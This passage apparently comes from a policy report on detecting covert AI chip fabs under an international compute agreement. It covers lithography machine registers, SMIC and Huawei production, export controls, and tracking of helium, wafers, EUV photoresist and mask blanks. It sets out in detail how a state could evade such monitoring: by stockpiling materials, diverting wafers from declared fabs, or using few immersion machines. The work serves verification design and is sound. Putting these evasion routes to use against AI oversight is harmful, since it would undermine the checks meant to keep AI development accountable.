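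The extra steps also spoil chips. If a fab exposes 12 layers four times each instead of once, it adds 36 exposures. If each ruined 1 per cent of the processors, the fab would lose about 30 per cent of the otherwise good ones. For SMIC's 5 nanometre process, Fedasiuk and Torres cite a 2025 estimate of costs 40 to 50 per cent above TSMC's and yields as low as 20 per cent. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, from December 2026, cites industry insiders who put the yield from this approach at about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80. Neither estimate comes from SMIC. Yield also depends on the size of the chip, so a large AI processor will have a lower yield than a phone processor from the same production line.

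Most commercial fabs couldn't tolerate yields of 20 to 40 per cent, but a government building a covert fab might. Even at those yields, the example fab would produce enough processors for Scher and Thiergart's hidden training run within four to nine months.

### What SMIC makes for Huawei

SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022. Their main buyer is Huawei, which designs Kirin processors for phones and Ascend processors for AI.

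SMIC has since struggled to develop much finer processes. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, described its newer N+3 process as roughly 6 nanometres. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports on a teardown of a phone processor made with N+3 and puts it in the 7 nanometre class. The chip is denser than its predecessors but much less efficient than foreign rivals. An analyst at the broker Bernstein told the Hindustan Times that China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their present tools.

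Huawei sounds more confident. It said in September 2026 that its Ascend 960 would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). Both claims could be true, since a better design or better packaging can speed up an AI chip without a finer process.

Estimates of how many Ascend chips SMIC makes are very uncertain. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, collects several of them. Fedasiuk and Torres add Huawei's target for 2026.

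| Year | Estimate | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | At most 200,000 Ascend chips made in China | US government |
| 2025 | The equivalent of 250,000 Ascend 910Cs | Press reports |
| 2025 | 800,000 Ascend 910Cs | Industry analysis that includes stockpiled parts |
| 2026 | About 300,000 Ascend 910Cs if memory stays scarce | The same industry analysis |
| 2026 | 1.6 million processors before packaging | Huawei's target |

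The estimates partly measure different things. Fedasiuk and Torres say that most of the AI chips Huawei shipped in 2025 contained processors that TSMC had made before American sanctions took effect, so shipments are a poor measure of SMIC's production. The 2026 target is for bare processors, enough for 800,000 AI chips if each package held two.

Analysts also disagree about what is limiting production. The industry analysis in the table identifies HBM as the constraint, while *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) points to the shortage of 7 nanometre production lines. IAPS expects China's output of AI chips in 2026 to be only 1 to 2 per cent of US companies' output.

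The highest and lowest outside estimates of national output for 2025 differ by 600,000 chips, which is more than the 360,000 processors the example fab makes in a year. Inspectors therefore couldn't detect a covert fab of that size by comparing such estimates with the number of chips in use.

### How many immersion machines there are

ASML accounts for about 90 per cent of immersion machine shipments, and Nikon of Japan makes most of the rest. A machine costs $60 million to $80 million, according to Nick Brown of the think tank Center for Technology and Statecraft in *The Lithography Lever*, an October 2026 ChinaTalk interview.

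No good public figure exists for the number of immersion machines in use worldwide, but sales give a rough idea. ASML shipped 129 in 2024, and the earliest models date from the 2000s. If it sold an average of 50 to 100 a year over 18 years, the total would be between 900 and 1,800. Most of those are probably still running, because ASML's machines last a long time. A world register of them would need perhaps three to six times as many entries as one for EUV machines.

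China's share is better documented. According to one estimate in the Hindustan Times, Chinese fabs have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The article doesn't say whether this includes older "dry" machines, which work without water, but it almost certainly doesn't. China bought 59 per cent of all the lithography machines ASML sold in 2024, or nearly 250, so a count of every type would be far higher. Brown's estimate that China imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025 fits much better, because those imports would have raised the total from about 160 to 340.

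Most of these machines make ordinary chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nanometre chips, which go mainly into cars and consumer electronics. Its memory makers also use immersion machines.

Chinese companies have started to build their own DUV lithography machines. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun production. TrendForce (2026) gives targets of about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and says some critical parts still come from Japan. The bank UBS expects high-volume production in two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Brown thinks China won't make enough machines of the necessary quality to expand its AI chip production much until some way into the 2030s.

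The Chinese announcements may be exaggerated. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, warns that Beijing has often overstated its progress on chipmaking equipment. But even five Chinese-made machines a year would be enough to equip a covert fab, and they would not appear in ASML's or Nikon's sales records.

### How few a covert fab would need

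Suppose that the example fab puts every lithography step on an immersion machine, including the simple ones that cheaper machines could handle. With 80 steps and the 36 extra exposures from above, its 1,000 wafers a month need 116,000 exposures. The models that China mostly buys can expose at least 275 wafers an hour. Running 70 per cent of the time, one machine would manage

275 × 720 × 0.7 ≈ 138,600 exposures a month

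One machine would therefore be just enough. A real plant would use two or three so that a single breakdown wouldn't stop production. Three machines are less than 1 per cent of China's total and at most a third of 1 per cent of the world's.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much of China's immersion lithography capacity AI processors would use. If SMIC met Huawei's 2026 target with 60 processors to a wafer and a 40 per cent yield, it would need about 67,000 wafers and 7.7 million exposures. At the rate above, 340 machines could make about 565 million exposures a year. AI processors would use 1.4 per cent of that capacity, or 2.7 per cent if the yield were only 20 per cent. HBM would add to that share. The equivalent share for EUV machines worldwide was probably between a quarter and a half.

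Owning an immersion machine is also a weaker sign of capability. It shows that the owner can make 28 nanometre chips, which is unremarkable. Making 7 nanometre chips also requires good etching and deposition machines and engineers who know how to combine multiple exposures. Ball (2025), of the Foundation for American Innovation, testified to Congress that the same machines can make both grades of chip.

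A register is still useful despite both weaknesses. The machines are large, expensive and individually numbered, so item accounting works for them as it does for EUV machines. If an agreement required every owner to declare them, a hidden one would be suspicious, because a maker of car chips has little reason to hide its equipment. But a register can't show whether a declared fab is printing car chips or AI processors, which is the use that governments spent several years trying to control.

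### Controls by plant and process

The American rules of October 2022 were meant to stop advanced chipmaking in China while letting ordinary chipmaking continue. For logic chips, which include processors, the threshold was 16 or 14 nanometres. A few types of machine needed a licence for any buyer in China. Most others needed one if they were going to a plant that made advanced chips, but generally not if the plant made older ones.

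Whether a process falls within limits like these depends on how feature size is defined. According to Patel and colleagues, one process at the memory maker CXMT fell under the 2022 rules. A year later, the US government changed how it calculated feature size, which put the same process just outside the limit. CXMT also relabelled the process, from 17 or 18.5 nanometres to 19.

The rules for lithography machines had a bigger gap. In late 2023, the Dutch government restricted exports to China of ASML's three most advanced immersion models. The next most advanced, the NXT:1980i, can also print 7 nanometre chips, but it needed an American licence only if it was going to certain advanced plants. The House Select Committee on the CCP found, using sales data supplied by the toolmakers, that Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold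 rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024.

Ball told Congress that China either stockpiles the machines it buys for older chips or diverts them to advanced production. China makes too many 28 nanometre chips for that to be true of every machine, but a covert fab would need only two or three of them.

SMIC's fabs show how hard it is to separate advanced chipmaking from older chipmaking. Patel and colleagues found two SMIC fabs joined by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. The two worked as a single fab with one continuous clean room, but counted as separate fabs under US rules. One worked on advanced processors and was on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The other said it made only older chips and could import most tools freely.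 Patel and colleagues infer that the two shared equipment, but they don't show that any particular wafer crossed the bridge, which would require access to the production records.

Licensing didn't stop the flow of equipment either. SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020, but the US Commerce Department presumed denial only for equipment "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nanometres or below. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. The department approved 110, refused 22, and left the rest pending or returned them without a decision. The committee had no details of the goods but thought they were very likely less advanced equipment, which the presumption of denial didn't cover.

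Huawei was building a network of fabs that didn't carry its name. Several presented themselves as makers of memory or other ordinary chips. Patel and colleagues cite Pengjin High-Tech, a start-up that was not on the Entity List and was building a clean room across the street from PXW, an advanced chipmaker that was on it. They estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

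### How outsiders found the plants

These plants were large buildings with company names, and foreign suppliers delivered to them, so none was a covert fab in the strict sense. Even so, outsiders took years to work out who controlled them and what they made.

Company records showed that three of the chipmakers (SwaySure, PXW and Pengxinxu) have the same owner, an investment company belonging to the city of Shenzhen. The investment company also owns SiCarrier, which is trying to build Chinese replacements for ASML's machines. Ownership records are less useful when one company controls another without holding shares in it. In autumn 2025, the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to any firm at least half owned by a firm already subject to them, and the House Select Committee on the CCP pointed out that Chinese firms can cooperate without formal links.

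Satellite images showed which buildings stood next to each other. Such images can reveal a bridge between two fabs, but not what crosses it. Patel and colleagues said finding pairs of adjacent buildings took them very little time, and they recommended that the government update its list monthly and check the neighbours of listed plants.

Tool orders were probably the best early sign. In 2024, the American toolmaker Lam Research sold about $900 million less to Chinese companies already on US restricted lists, and about $2 billion more to companies that the US added later. The committee saw this in the company's figures only after an 11-month investigation, with the toolmakers' cooperation.

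Teardowns, in which engineers open a finished chip and measure its structures, give the most direct proof of what a process can do. They are also the last evidence to arrive, because someone has to buy the chip first. They would not help with a covert fab that supplied only its own government, because its chips would never go on sale.

The equipment had often arrived by the time officials acted. SwaySure, Pengxinxu and a third company, SiEn, were among the top Chinese customers of all five leading toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. Leading members of the committee wrote to the Commerce Department about the three companies in October 2024. The United States listed them that December, as part of a package of rules that Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* describes as centred on Huawei and SMIC.

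Patel and colleagues concluded that governments should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable and assume that they can't control how a machine is used after delivery. This is reasonable for exporting countries without a right of entry. Inspectors under an international agreement could do better if they were allowed inside, but the wafer bridge suggests that they would need access to whole sites, because a fab could otherwise declare one building and keep inspectors out of the next.

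### The law in December 2026, and the attempt to change it

ASML can't ship EUV machines or its best immersion models to China, but the Dutch government licenses certain older immersion models case by case. The United States restricts sales to listed companies and to plants that make advanced chips, but its allies have only partly copied those rules. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international export control forum for such goods, works by consensus and includes Russia, which makes new restrictions there unlikely.

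The main proposal for closing the gap is the MATCH Act. The Senate bill, introduced in April 2026, would give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching restrictions, with a possible 90-day extension, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. If diplomacy failed and further delay would seriously harm US security, the Commerce Department would itself have to restrict the foreign equipment. The bill covers immersion machines, as well as repairs, software updates and technical help at designated Chinese plants. Its sponsors want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes, and Congress is due to decide within weeks.

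Fedasiuk and Torres published a similar plan in the same month. They would have regulators judge a machine by measurable properties, such as its wavelength, its aperture and how precisely it aligns one layer with the next, and ignore what the buyer promises to make. They would also presume denial for every buyer in China and stop ASML from servicing the capable machines already there. They give up on separating permitted from forbidden use. IAPS supports the general approach, observing that the most effective controls have kept a type of machine out of China altogether.

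Brown makes the most detailed case for acting soon. He calculates that even if all the machines already in China made only AI chips, they couldn't match American AI chip production before 2035 and would reach about a tenth of it. If imports continued at the pace of 2024 and 2025, China could come close to matching American production within ten years in some scenarios. These are upper limits, since he assumes that China solves its problems with etching and deposition. The forecast also depends on how fast American production grows.

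The Dutch government has rejected the bill. It calls the bill's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable" and wants to keep deciding on licences case by case, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said on a visit to Beijing in November that his government was working to stop the bill from passing. The European Commission also wants Congress to drop it.

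ASML's finance chief estimates that a full ban on servicing would reduce the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and its operating income by 16 to 17 per cent. ASML has been less worried in the past about losing new sales in China, and the House committee quotes a former chief executive as saying that the fabs would be built elsewhere and the outlook for 2030 wouldn't change much. ASML already expects China's share of its sales to fall from 29 per cent in 2025 to about 20 per cent in 2026, so the financial loss is probably not the strongest objection to a ban.

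The harm to other industries is harder to dismiss. Without new machines, China couldn't expand its production of 28 nanometre chips, and carmakers and electronics firms around the world would face shortages. Older memory chips would also become scarcer when prices are already high.

Critics also say a ban would speed up China's development of its own machines. The House committee replies that Beijing is already spending so heavily that its toolmakers may not be able to absorb more money. That is a fair answer about money, but a Chinese lithography company also needs customers and experienced staff, and a ban would supply both. The Hindustan Times article cites a lithography veteran who expects a servicing ban to hand ASML's machines in China to Shanghai Aishengna, a would-be competitor that could hire ASML's local technicians and take the machines apart.

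The bill would nonetheless have its most immediate effect through servicing. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+, so a ban on sales alone would take a long time to hurt them. IO+ estimates that yields would decline after 12 to 18 months at fabs that lost ASML's maintenance. Patel and colleagues thought in 2024 that an American cut-off of all foreign equipment and service could cripple existing fabs within six months.

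A servicing ban would seriously hamper tracking, though, because it would end the service visits that a register would rely on. Patel and colleagues also list the loss of the operating data that tools send back to their manufacturers as a drawback of a cut-off, but they are unsure how valuable the data is, since Chinese law already prevents US companies from sharing it with foreign parties. The House committee recommended location trackers for equipment that China may still buy. Those would help with new machines, but the 340 or so already in Chinese fabs were sold without a tracker requirement.

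## Raw materials, wafers, gases and photoresists

A covert fab that already had its machines would still have to buy silicon, gases and chemicals for as long as it ran. Some of these goods have many other buyers and some have almost none. Helium is also used in balloons, but hardly anyone without an EUV machine has a reason to buy EUV photoresist. Scher and Thiergart's doubt that such goods are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking therefore applies more to helium than to EUV photoresist.

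*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan for pausing the largest AI training runs worldwide. It lists "Monitoring Key Materials" among its tools for tracing computing power, and says that each tool targets a chokepoint in the supply chain. A material is a chokepoint if few firms sell it and its buyers can't do without it. A chokepoint makes it easier for a government to cut off supplies, but inspectors still need another way to find out which buyer is running a covert fab.

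### Quartz, helium and neon

Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles made from high-purity quartz, and impurities in the crucible can end up in the silicon. *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a US Geological Survey summary (Goodin, 2026), lists two American producers, both near Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Their quartz is more than 99.999 per cent pure. Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, India and Russia also produce high-purity quartz. Makers of solar cells use the same kind of crucible, and other quartz goes into fibre-optic cables, lamps and special glass.

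A fab that buys finished wafers never handles these crucibles, so inspectors following quartz records would have to go through a crucible maker and then a wafer maker to reach a fab. The records are also poor, because US customs codes group high-purity quartz with other sand and quartz, and Goodin says nobody can reliably estimate the trade from these records.

During etching, fabs blow helium over the back of the wafer to carry heat away and keep the temperature even, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University explains in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, an Associated Press report by Chan (2026). Fabs also use helium in deposition and to look for leaks. Gas companies separate it from natural gas, and only a few countries have enough of it. The United States produced 81 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres in 2025, and Qatar produced 63 million, according to *Helium and Rare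 Gases* by Goodin (2026).

A covert fab's helium order would be tiny. If chipmakers use 17 per cent of the world's helium, in proportion to the area of silicon they process, the example fab would need about 3,300 cubic metres a year, because it processes about a ten-thousandth of the total area (calculated below). It may need more, since advanced chips require more etching than ordinary ones, but even five times that amount would cost less than $200,000 a year at the American price of $12 per cubic metre. Americans use over 500 times that larger amount to lift balloons and airships.

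The lasers that produce light for immersion DUV machines contain neon. EUV machines don't use these lasers, so neon use rises and falls with use of the older immersion machines, which SMIC relies on. Industrial plants extract neon, krypton and xenon from the air. Chipmakers use krypton in the lasers of even older lithography machines, and both krypton and xenon in some etching.

Neon became scarce in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*, South Korea responded by looking for other suppliers and starting to produce its own neon. In 2025, supplies of rare gases from Russia and Ukraine were still limited, but American neon imports had doubled since 2021, from 60 to 120 million litres, so buyers had evidently found other sources.

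The table gives the latest figures. The gas percentages are shares of American use, and worldwide shares could be quite different because most advanced fabs are in Asia.

| Material | Volume in 2025 | Share used for chips | Share for 3–5 nm processors | Share for AI processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-purity quartz | About 100,000 tonnes (US only) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Helium | 190 million cubic metres | Under 17% | Unknown | Unknown |
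| Neon | 800 million litres | 32% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Krypton | 110 million litres | 67% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Xenon | 12 million litres | 36% | Unknown | Unknown |
| Silicon wafers | 12,973 million square inches | Nearly all | About 3% | About 0.3% |

The helium figure is an upper limit, because Goodin counts semiconductors together with fibre optics and controlled atmospheres. Krypton has the highest share among the gases, with two-thirds going to chips. That share is a weak reason to track it, because those chips include memory and ordinary processors of every kind, and a new krypton customer could be almost any chipmaker or a lamp factory.

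### The silicon calculation

Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan, GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and SK Siltron of South Korea make most of the world's large wafers. The trade association SEMI (2026) measures shipments by area because wafers come in several sizes. It reports shipments of 12,973 million square inches in 2025, worth $11.4 billion, and names AI processors and HBM as the main sources of growth.

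AI processors still use very little of this silicon. Epoch AI's estimate of 400,000 wafers for the four largest designers comes to about 44 million square inches, or 0.3 per cent of the total. HBM uses much more, at about 4 per cent of all silicon in 2026, based on the earlier estimate of its share of DRAM wafers and a guess that DRAM makers use a sixth of the world's silicon.

The example fab's share is a simple division. A 300-millimetre wafer is 11.81 inches across.

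area of one wafer = π × (11.81 ÷ 2)² ≈ 109.6 square inches

area used in a year = 12,000 × 109.6 ≈ 1.31 million square inches

share of world shipments = 1.31 ÷ 12,973 ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent

SEMI publishes its totals to the nearest million square inches, so the example fab would change the last digit by about one. Industry forecasts miss by far more than that. In late October 2025, SEMI (2025) forecast a total of 12,824 million square inches for the year. The gap between that forecast and the final figure would supply more than 110 example fabs.

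Now suppose that inspectors try to draw up a material balance for the whole world, comparing what the wafer suppliers ship with what declared fabs use and hold in stock. To detect a loss reliably, they need it to be about 3.3 times the standard error of the balance. The error could therefore be no more than

1.31 million ÷ 3.3 ≈ 0.4 million square inches

This is about 3,600 wafers out of the equivalent of 118 million shipped worldwide, or 0.003 per cent. If the balance had an error of 1 per cent, which would be respectable for a worldwide account, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably find would be 3.9 million wafers, enough to supply about 325 example fabs.

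The comparison will get worse as the industry grows. Suppliers shipped 3,275 million square inches of wafers in the first quarter of 2026 and 3,573 million in the second, according to SEMI's April and July figures. The October 2025 forecast for all of 2028 was 15,485 million.

Wafers are separate objects, so an agreement could require suppliers to number each one, and then compare the numbers on the wafers shipped with those on the wafers fabs received. That would avoid measurement error, but it wouldn't reveal a declared fab that passed some of its wafers on. A fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month could supply the example fab by claiming that it broke 2 per cent of them or used them for tests. Inspectors could ask to see the pieces, but they would have to do so at every 300-millimetre fab in the world, including those that make chips for washing machines.

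### Ordinary photoresists and etching chemicals

Each grade of photoresist is made for the light of a particular type of lithography machine. Makers of displays and circuit boards use materials similar to the simplest grades. Immersion machines need a more refined grade, much of which Japanese companies supply. Plants that make 28 nanometre car chips on immersion machines also need this grade, so if we already know a plant has such a machine, we learn nothing more about its owner from the purchase.

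The quantities are also small. If the example fab copied SMIC, it would make 116,000 exposures a month. Assuming a coating machine uses two millilitres of resist for each exposure, the fab would need about 230 litres a month, slightly more than a standard oil drum holds.

The machines that coat wafers with photoresist might be easier to track than the photoresist itself. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, written for the Emerging Technology Observatory, reports that two Japanese companies, Screen and Tokyo Electron, made 96 per cent of the coating machines for EUV and DUV lithography around 2021. Each machine has a serial number and stays where its owner installs it, so inspectors could add it to the register of lithography machines.

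Etching gases mostly contain fluorine, chlorine or bromine, and fabs clean their wafers with hydrofluoric acid and other liquids. Factories that make refrigerants, plastics, medicines and flame retardants need the same elements in far larger amounts. South Korea imports 90 per cent of its bromine from Israel, according to Tom's Hardware, so bromine supply is a concern for its chipmakers. But bromine has so many other uses that buying it doesn't show that a company makes chips.

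Inspectors could narrow their search somewhat by tracking only acid with impurities of a few parts per billion or less, a purity that refrigerant factories don't need. But a government building a covert fab could get round this by buying ordinary acid and purifying it, which takes skill but is much easier than making a 7 nanometre chip.

### EUV photoresists, mask blanks and pellicles

EUV machines need their own photoresist. Each EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a photon from an immersion machine, so the same dose contains fewer photons and the resist must use each one efficiently. A handful of mostly Japanese companies sell it, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm. Their customers are the five or so chipmakers that own EUV machines, plus a few research centres.

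All EUV photoresist goes to advanced chips or to research on them. AI chips' share of it should be close to their share of EUV exposures, somewhere between a quarter and a half in 2026. The shares of helium and silicon that go to advanced chips and to AI chips are far smaller.

Adding up the world's supply would still not reveal a covert fab, because the fab's share would be too small to notice. The example fab's 20 EUV layers would need 240,000 exposures a year, whereas 300 EUV machines, each processing 160 wafers an hour for 70 per cent of the year, would make about 294 million.

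240,000 ÷ 294 million ≈ 0.08 per cent

The covert fab's share of EUV resist would be eight times its share of silicon, but a world balance of resist would still need an error below 0.025 per cent to reveal the fab. That accuracy is very hard to reach because most of the liquid spins off the wafer as waste during coating, and each fab chooses its own recipe. At two millilitres per exposure, the covert fab would need 40 litres a month, which an employee could drive away in a van.

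The customer list is much more useful than the balance. If suppliers deliver EUV resist to a few dozen known addresses, an order from a new address would stand out. A declared fab could still pass on a little of its supply, so the check would mainly catch a state that had no EUV fab to take resist from, or didn't dare to involve one.

A mask blank is the plate on which a mask maker writes a chip pattern to make a photomask. An EUV blank is a very flat piece of special glass with dozens of thin layers that reflect the light. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, make nearly all EUV blanks. According to Lin, Japan supplies 53 per cent of advanced photomasks, the United States 40 per cent and Taiwan 7 per cent, and Japan's JEOL and NuFlare supply 91 per cent of the electron-beam machines that write masks. A covert fab making its own masks would need one of these machines as well as the blanks.

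Mask blanks are better suited to tracking than any other consumable in this section. They are solid plates that a supplier can number, and a mask maker that spoils one still has the plate. Inspectors could ask for every spoiled blank back and notice if one was missing, which they can't do with gas or resist. If chipmakers let inspectors examine finished masks, the inspectors could also tell an AI processor from a phone processor before a fab printed any wafers.

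The number of mask blanks a fab uses, unlike the amount of resist, doesn't indicate how much it produces. The example fab would need 20 EUV masks for one processor design, whether it printed a thousand wafers or fifty thousand. Making those masks would take perhaps 40 blanks if half of them failed, and 40 blanks would fit in the boot of a car. AI designers order huge numbers of chips from a few designs, so AI chips probably use a smaller share of the world's blanks than of its EUV resist.

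A pellicle is a thin film that sits in front of the mask and keeps dust out of focus. An EUV pellicle has to be thin enough for the light to pass through it twice, on its way to the mask and back, and it gets so hot that the fab has to replace it regularly. Hardly any companies can make one, and Mitsui Chemicals of Japan is the best-known supplier. Any sale of EUV pellicles is therefore good evidence of EUV printing. But a fab can print without pellicles if it inspects its masks often and accepts some ruined chips, and a covert fab would already be accepting poor yields.

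### Deliveries as evidence that a fab is running

Tracking consumables would also help inspectors detect production. A register of machines shows who owns them, but an owner may leave a machine in a warehouse for years. A hidden fab that is printing chips needs a constant flow of supplies, so deliveries would show that it was operating, and their size would give some idea of its output. Inspectors who had missed the sale of the machine would get another chance every month to find the fab.

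This is a good argument against a fab that has to run for a decade, but a much weaker one against a fab that only needs to run long enough for a single violation. At the yields assumed earlier, the example fab would need about 3,300 wafers to make the 100,000 processors for Scher and Thiergart's hidden training run. If it used EUV, it would also need about 133 litres of resist. Wafers ship in boxes of 25, so these would fill about 134 boxes. A state could stockpile all of this before the agreement took effect and checks began.

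Stockpiling would cost very little. SEMI's figures imply an average price of about $96 for the area of a 300-millimetre wafer. Wafers for advanced chips cost more, but even at twice that price, ten years' supply for the example fab would cost only $23 million. Sealed wafers keep for a long time, and a fab can clean them again if their surfaces degrade. Quartz keeps indefinitely, neon keeps for years in a good cylinder, and mask blanks also last if stored properly.

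Photoresist slowly degrades in storage. Suppliers usually give it a shelf life of months, even when it is kept cold, and aged resist prints bad patterns. A covert fab that opened with a fresh stock would have to reorder within a year or so. It might have to do so before it had made many good processors, because a new fab first needs many months of trial runs. But a state that bought resist just before the last stage of its preparations could probably finish a short production run with it.

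Liquid helium is the hardest to store. Chan reports that its insulated containers stay cold enough for only 35 to 48 days, after which the helium boils and escapes through the valves. A covert fab without another way to store helium would need a delivery every few weeks. Hospitals, laboratories and welding firms also need deliveries that often, frequently from the same distributors, which makes a fab's deliveries harder to pick out. A fab could also store helium as a gas, which keeps much longer. American companies store the gas in underground caverns in Texas, and a plant that needed only a few thousand cubic metres could use pressurised tanks.

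A country could also get around the problem by producing the materials itself. China produced 3 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, nearly 200 times the generous estimate for the example fab. Its government announced more than 35 million tons of high-purity quartz reserves that April, though Goodin notes that the first tests gave 99.995 to 99.998 per cent purity, below the Spruce Pine standard. Wafers wouldn't be much of an obstacle either. The furnaces for growing silicon crystals come from few countries, but Lin points out that they have relatively low value and complexity, so other countries could learn to make them.

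EUV resist will be harder to replace, since chemists need EUV light to test it. That obstacle is beginning to ease in China, where EUVIC Optics says its prototype light source can already be used for these tests. If a Chinese chemical company succeeds in making the resist, it could supply a covert fab from within China, and no foreign supplier would see the deliveries.

The resupply argument therefore holds for EUV resist, and perhaps for pellicles, as long as the suppliers are foreign and willing to report. For the other materials, a covert fab could stockpile what it needs or buy it from a supplier with thousands of other customers.

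### The helium shortage of 2026

Helium, which fabs need, ran short in 2026. Qatar's state gas company stopped production on 2 March after Iranian drone attacks, cutting the world's helium supply by about 30 per cent. Further strikes that month did damage that the company said would take years to repair. Spot prices doubled. About 200 of the special containers used to transport helium, which cost around $1 million each, were stuck in the Middle East, so even suppliers with helium to sell had trouble moving it.

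The countries with the most chipmaking were also among the most exposed. South Korea bought 64.7 per cent of its helium from Qatar in 2025. Taiwan was more exposed still, taking nearly 88 per cent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar that year, up from 46 per cent four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). The Taiwanese figure covers rare gases as a group, which is how trade statistics often record them. US customs, for example, uses one code for helium, neon, krypton and xenon.

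Fabs seem to have kept running through the helium shortage. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), published in November, the chemist Sophia Hayes said she had heard of no company closing its plants. The American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor reported that one of its three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries. SK Hynix had said earlier in the year that it had enough stock and varied suppliers, and that there was "almost no chance" the shortage would affect it.

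Part of the explanation is that chipmakers are good customers. The consultant Phil Kornbluth told the Associated Press that in a shortage the helium industry serves critical users such as chipmakers and hospitals first. Feldgoise added that fabs would probably pay more, because helium is a small part of the cost of a chip. So if governments tried to cut off a covert fab's helium, the fab would be among the last buyers to run out, after less critical users such as balloon sellers.

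The shortage also changed the trade within a few months. Wang (2026) reports in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* that by July the United States had become the main source of helium and other rare gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. This makes any scheme that looks for unusual orders less effective, because an order from a new customer doesn't look unusual in a year when nearly every Asian fab is changing suppliers and filling its tanks.

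Government restrictions also made the trade harder to follow. China banned helium exports on 10 July, although it imports about 85 per cent or more of what it needs. The ban affected other countries because Chinese companies had been buying Russian helium and reselling some of it abroad, including in Europe, according to The Straits Times' *China temporarily bans helium exports as US-Iran tensions flare again* (2026). Helium carries no sign of where it came from, so inspectors would have to rely on what the intermediary told them. Russia had also introduced export controls, according to China Economic Review's *China bans helium exports amid global shortage* (2026). Such controls create records, as do the licences China requires for gallium, germanium and rare earths, but each government keeps its records separately.

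Stockpiling has also become ordinary policy. DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026) described China's plans in June, and companies in several countries drew on their inventories during the year. Before 2026, a large store of chipmaking gas might have seemed odd to an inspector. Now any official could explain it as a precaution against another war in the Gulf, and that explanation would very likely be true.

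The helium shortage gave officials in South Korea and the United States a reason to find out who buys how much, which an agreement could use. South Korea put helium on a list of 14 chip materials and types of equipment whose supply it is monitoring, and in October the US Energy Department added helium to its own list of critical materials, as Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) reports. But the officials want to know whether their own fabs will run short, and for that they can ignore a customer who takes a ten-thousandth of the supply.

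### Which materials deserve the doubt

Scher and Thiergart's doubt is justified for quartz, helium, neon, ordinary chemicals and silicon wafers, and AI's small share of their use is only part of the reason. Practically every wafer goes to a chipmaker, but tracking wafers would still work poorly because a covert fab needs so few of them and can get them from so many places. Better records wouldn't help much, because world accounts would have to be accurate to a few thousandths of one per cent, and the suspected state would supply some of the numbers.

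EUV photoresist and EUV mask blanks are used for advanced chips in general, not only AI chips, but they have few sellers and few legitimate buyers, so the doubt about tracking materials mostly doesn't apply to them. An agreement could require perhaps a dozen companies to report every delivery address for the resist and the serial number of every blank. This would cost little compared with inspecting even one chemical industry.

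It would also catch fewer cheats than it seems to. A covert fab that copied SMIC's method would use immersion machines and buy none of these materials. If a fab used a stolen ASML machine, the theft would already show in the register. The reports would add most in a case like the Shenzhen prototype, where a state builds an unlisted EUV machine but still needs foreign resist and blanks to print with it.

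For now, that state would have to buy them mainly from Japan. The Japanese government could require most of the reports without waiting for an international body. China would probably respond by trying harder to replace the Japanese suppliers, and once it had, their delivery records would no longer show whether a Chinese EUV machine was running.

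## Cleanroom components and machine parts

A covert fab that copied SMIC would never order EUV photoresist, but it would still need a cleanroom and spare parts for its machines. Scher and Thiergart list cleanroom components among the things to monitor, without saying whether they think this would work. Monitoring most of these components probably wouldn't work, because hospitals, drug makers and battery plants buy them too. Parts for chipmaking machines are more promising to monitor, though an unusual order may lead inspectors to a repair workshop instead of a fab.

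### What a cleanroom contains

Much of a cleanroom's equipment moves air. Fans push it down through fine filters in the ceiling and out through holes in the floor, which carries dust away from the wafers. The international standard ISO 14644-1 grades rooms by the number of particles left in the air. For a room of class *N*, the limit is approximately

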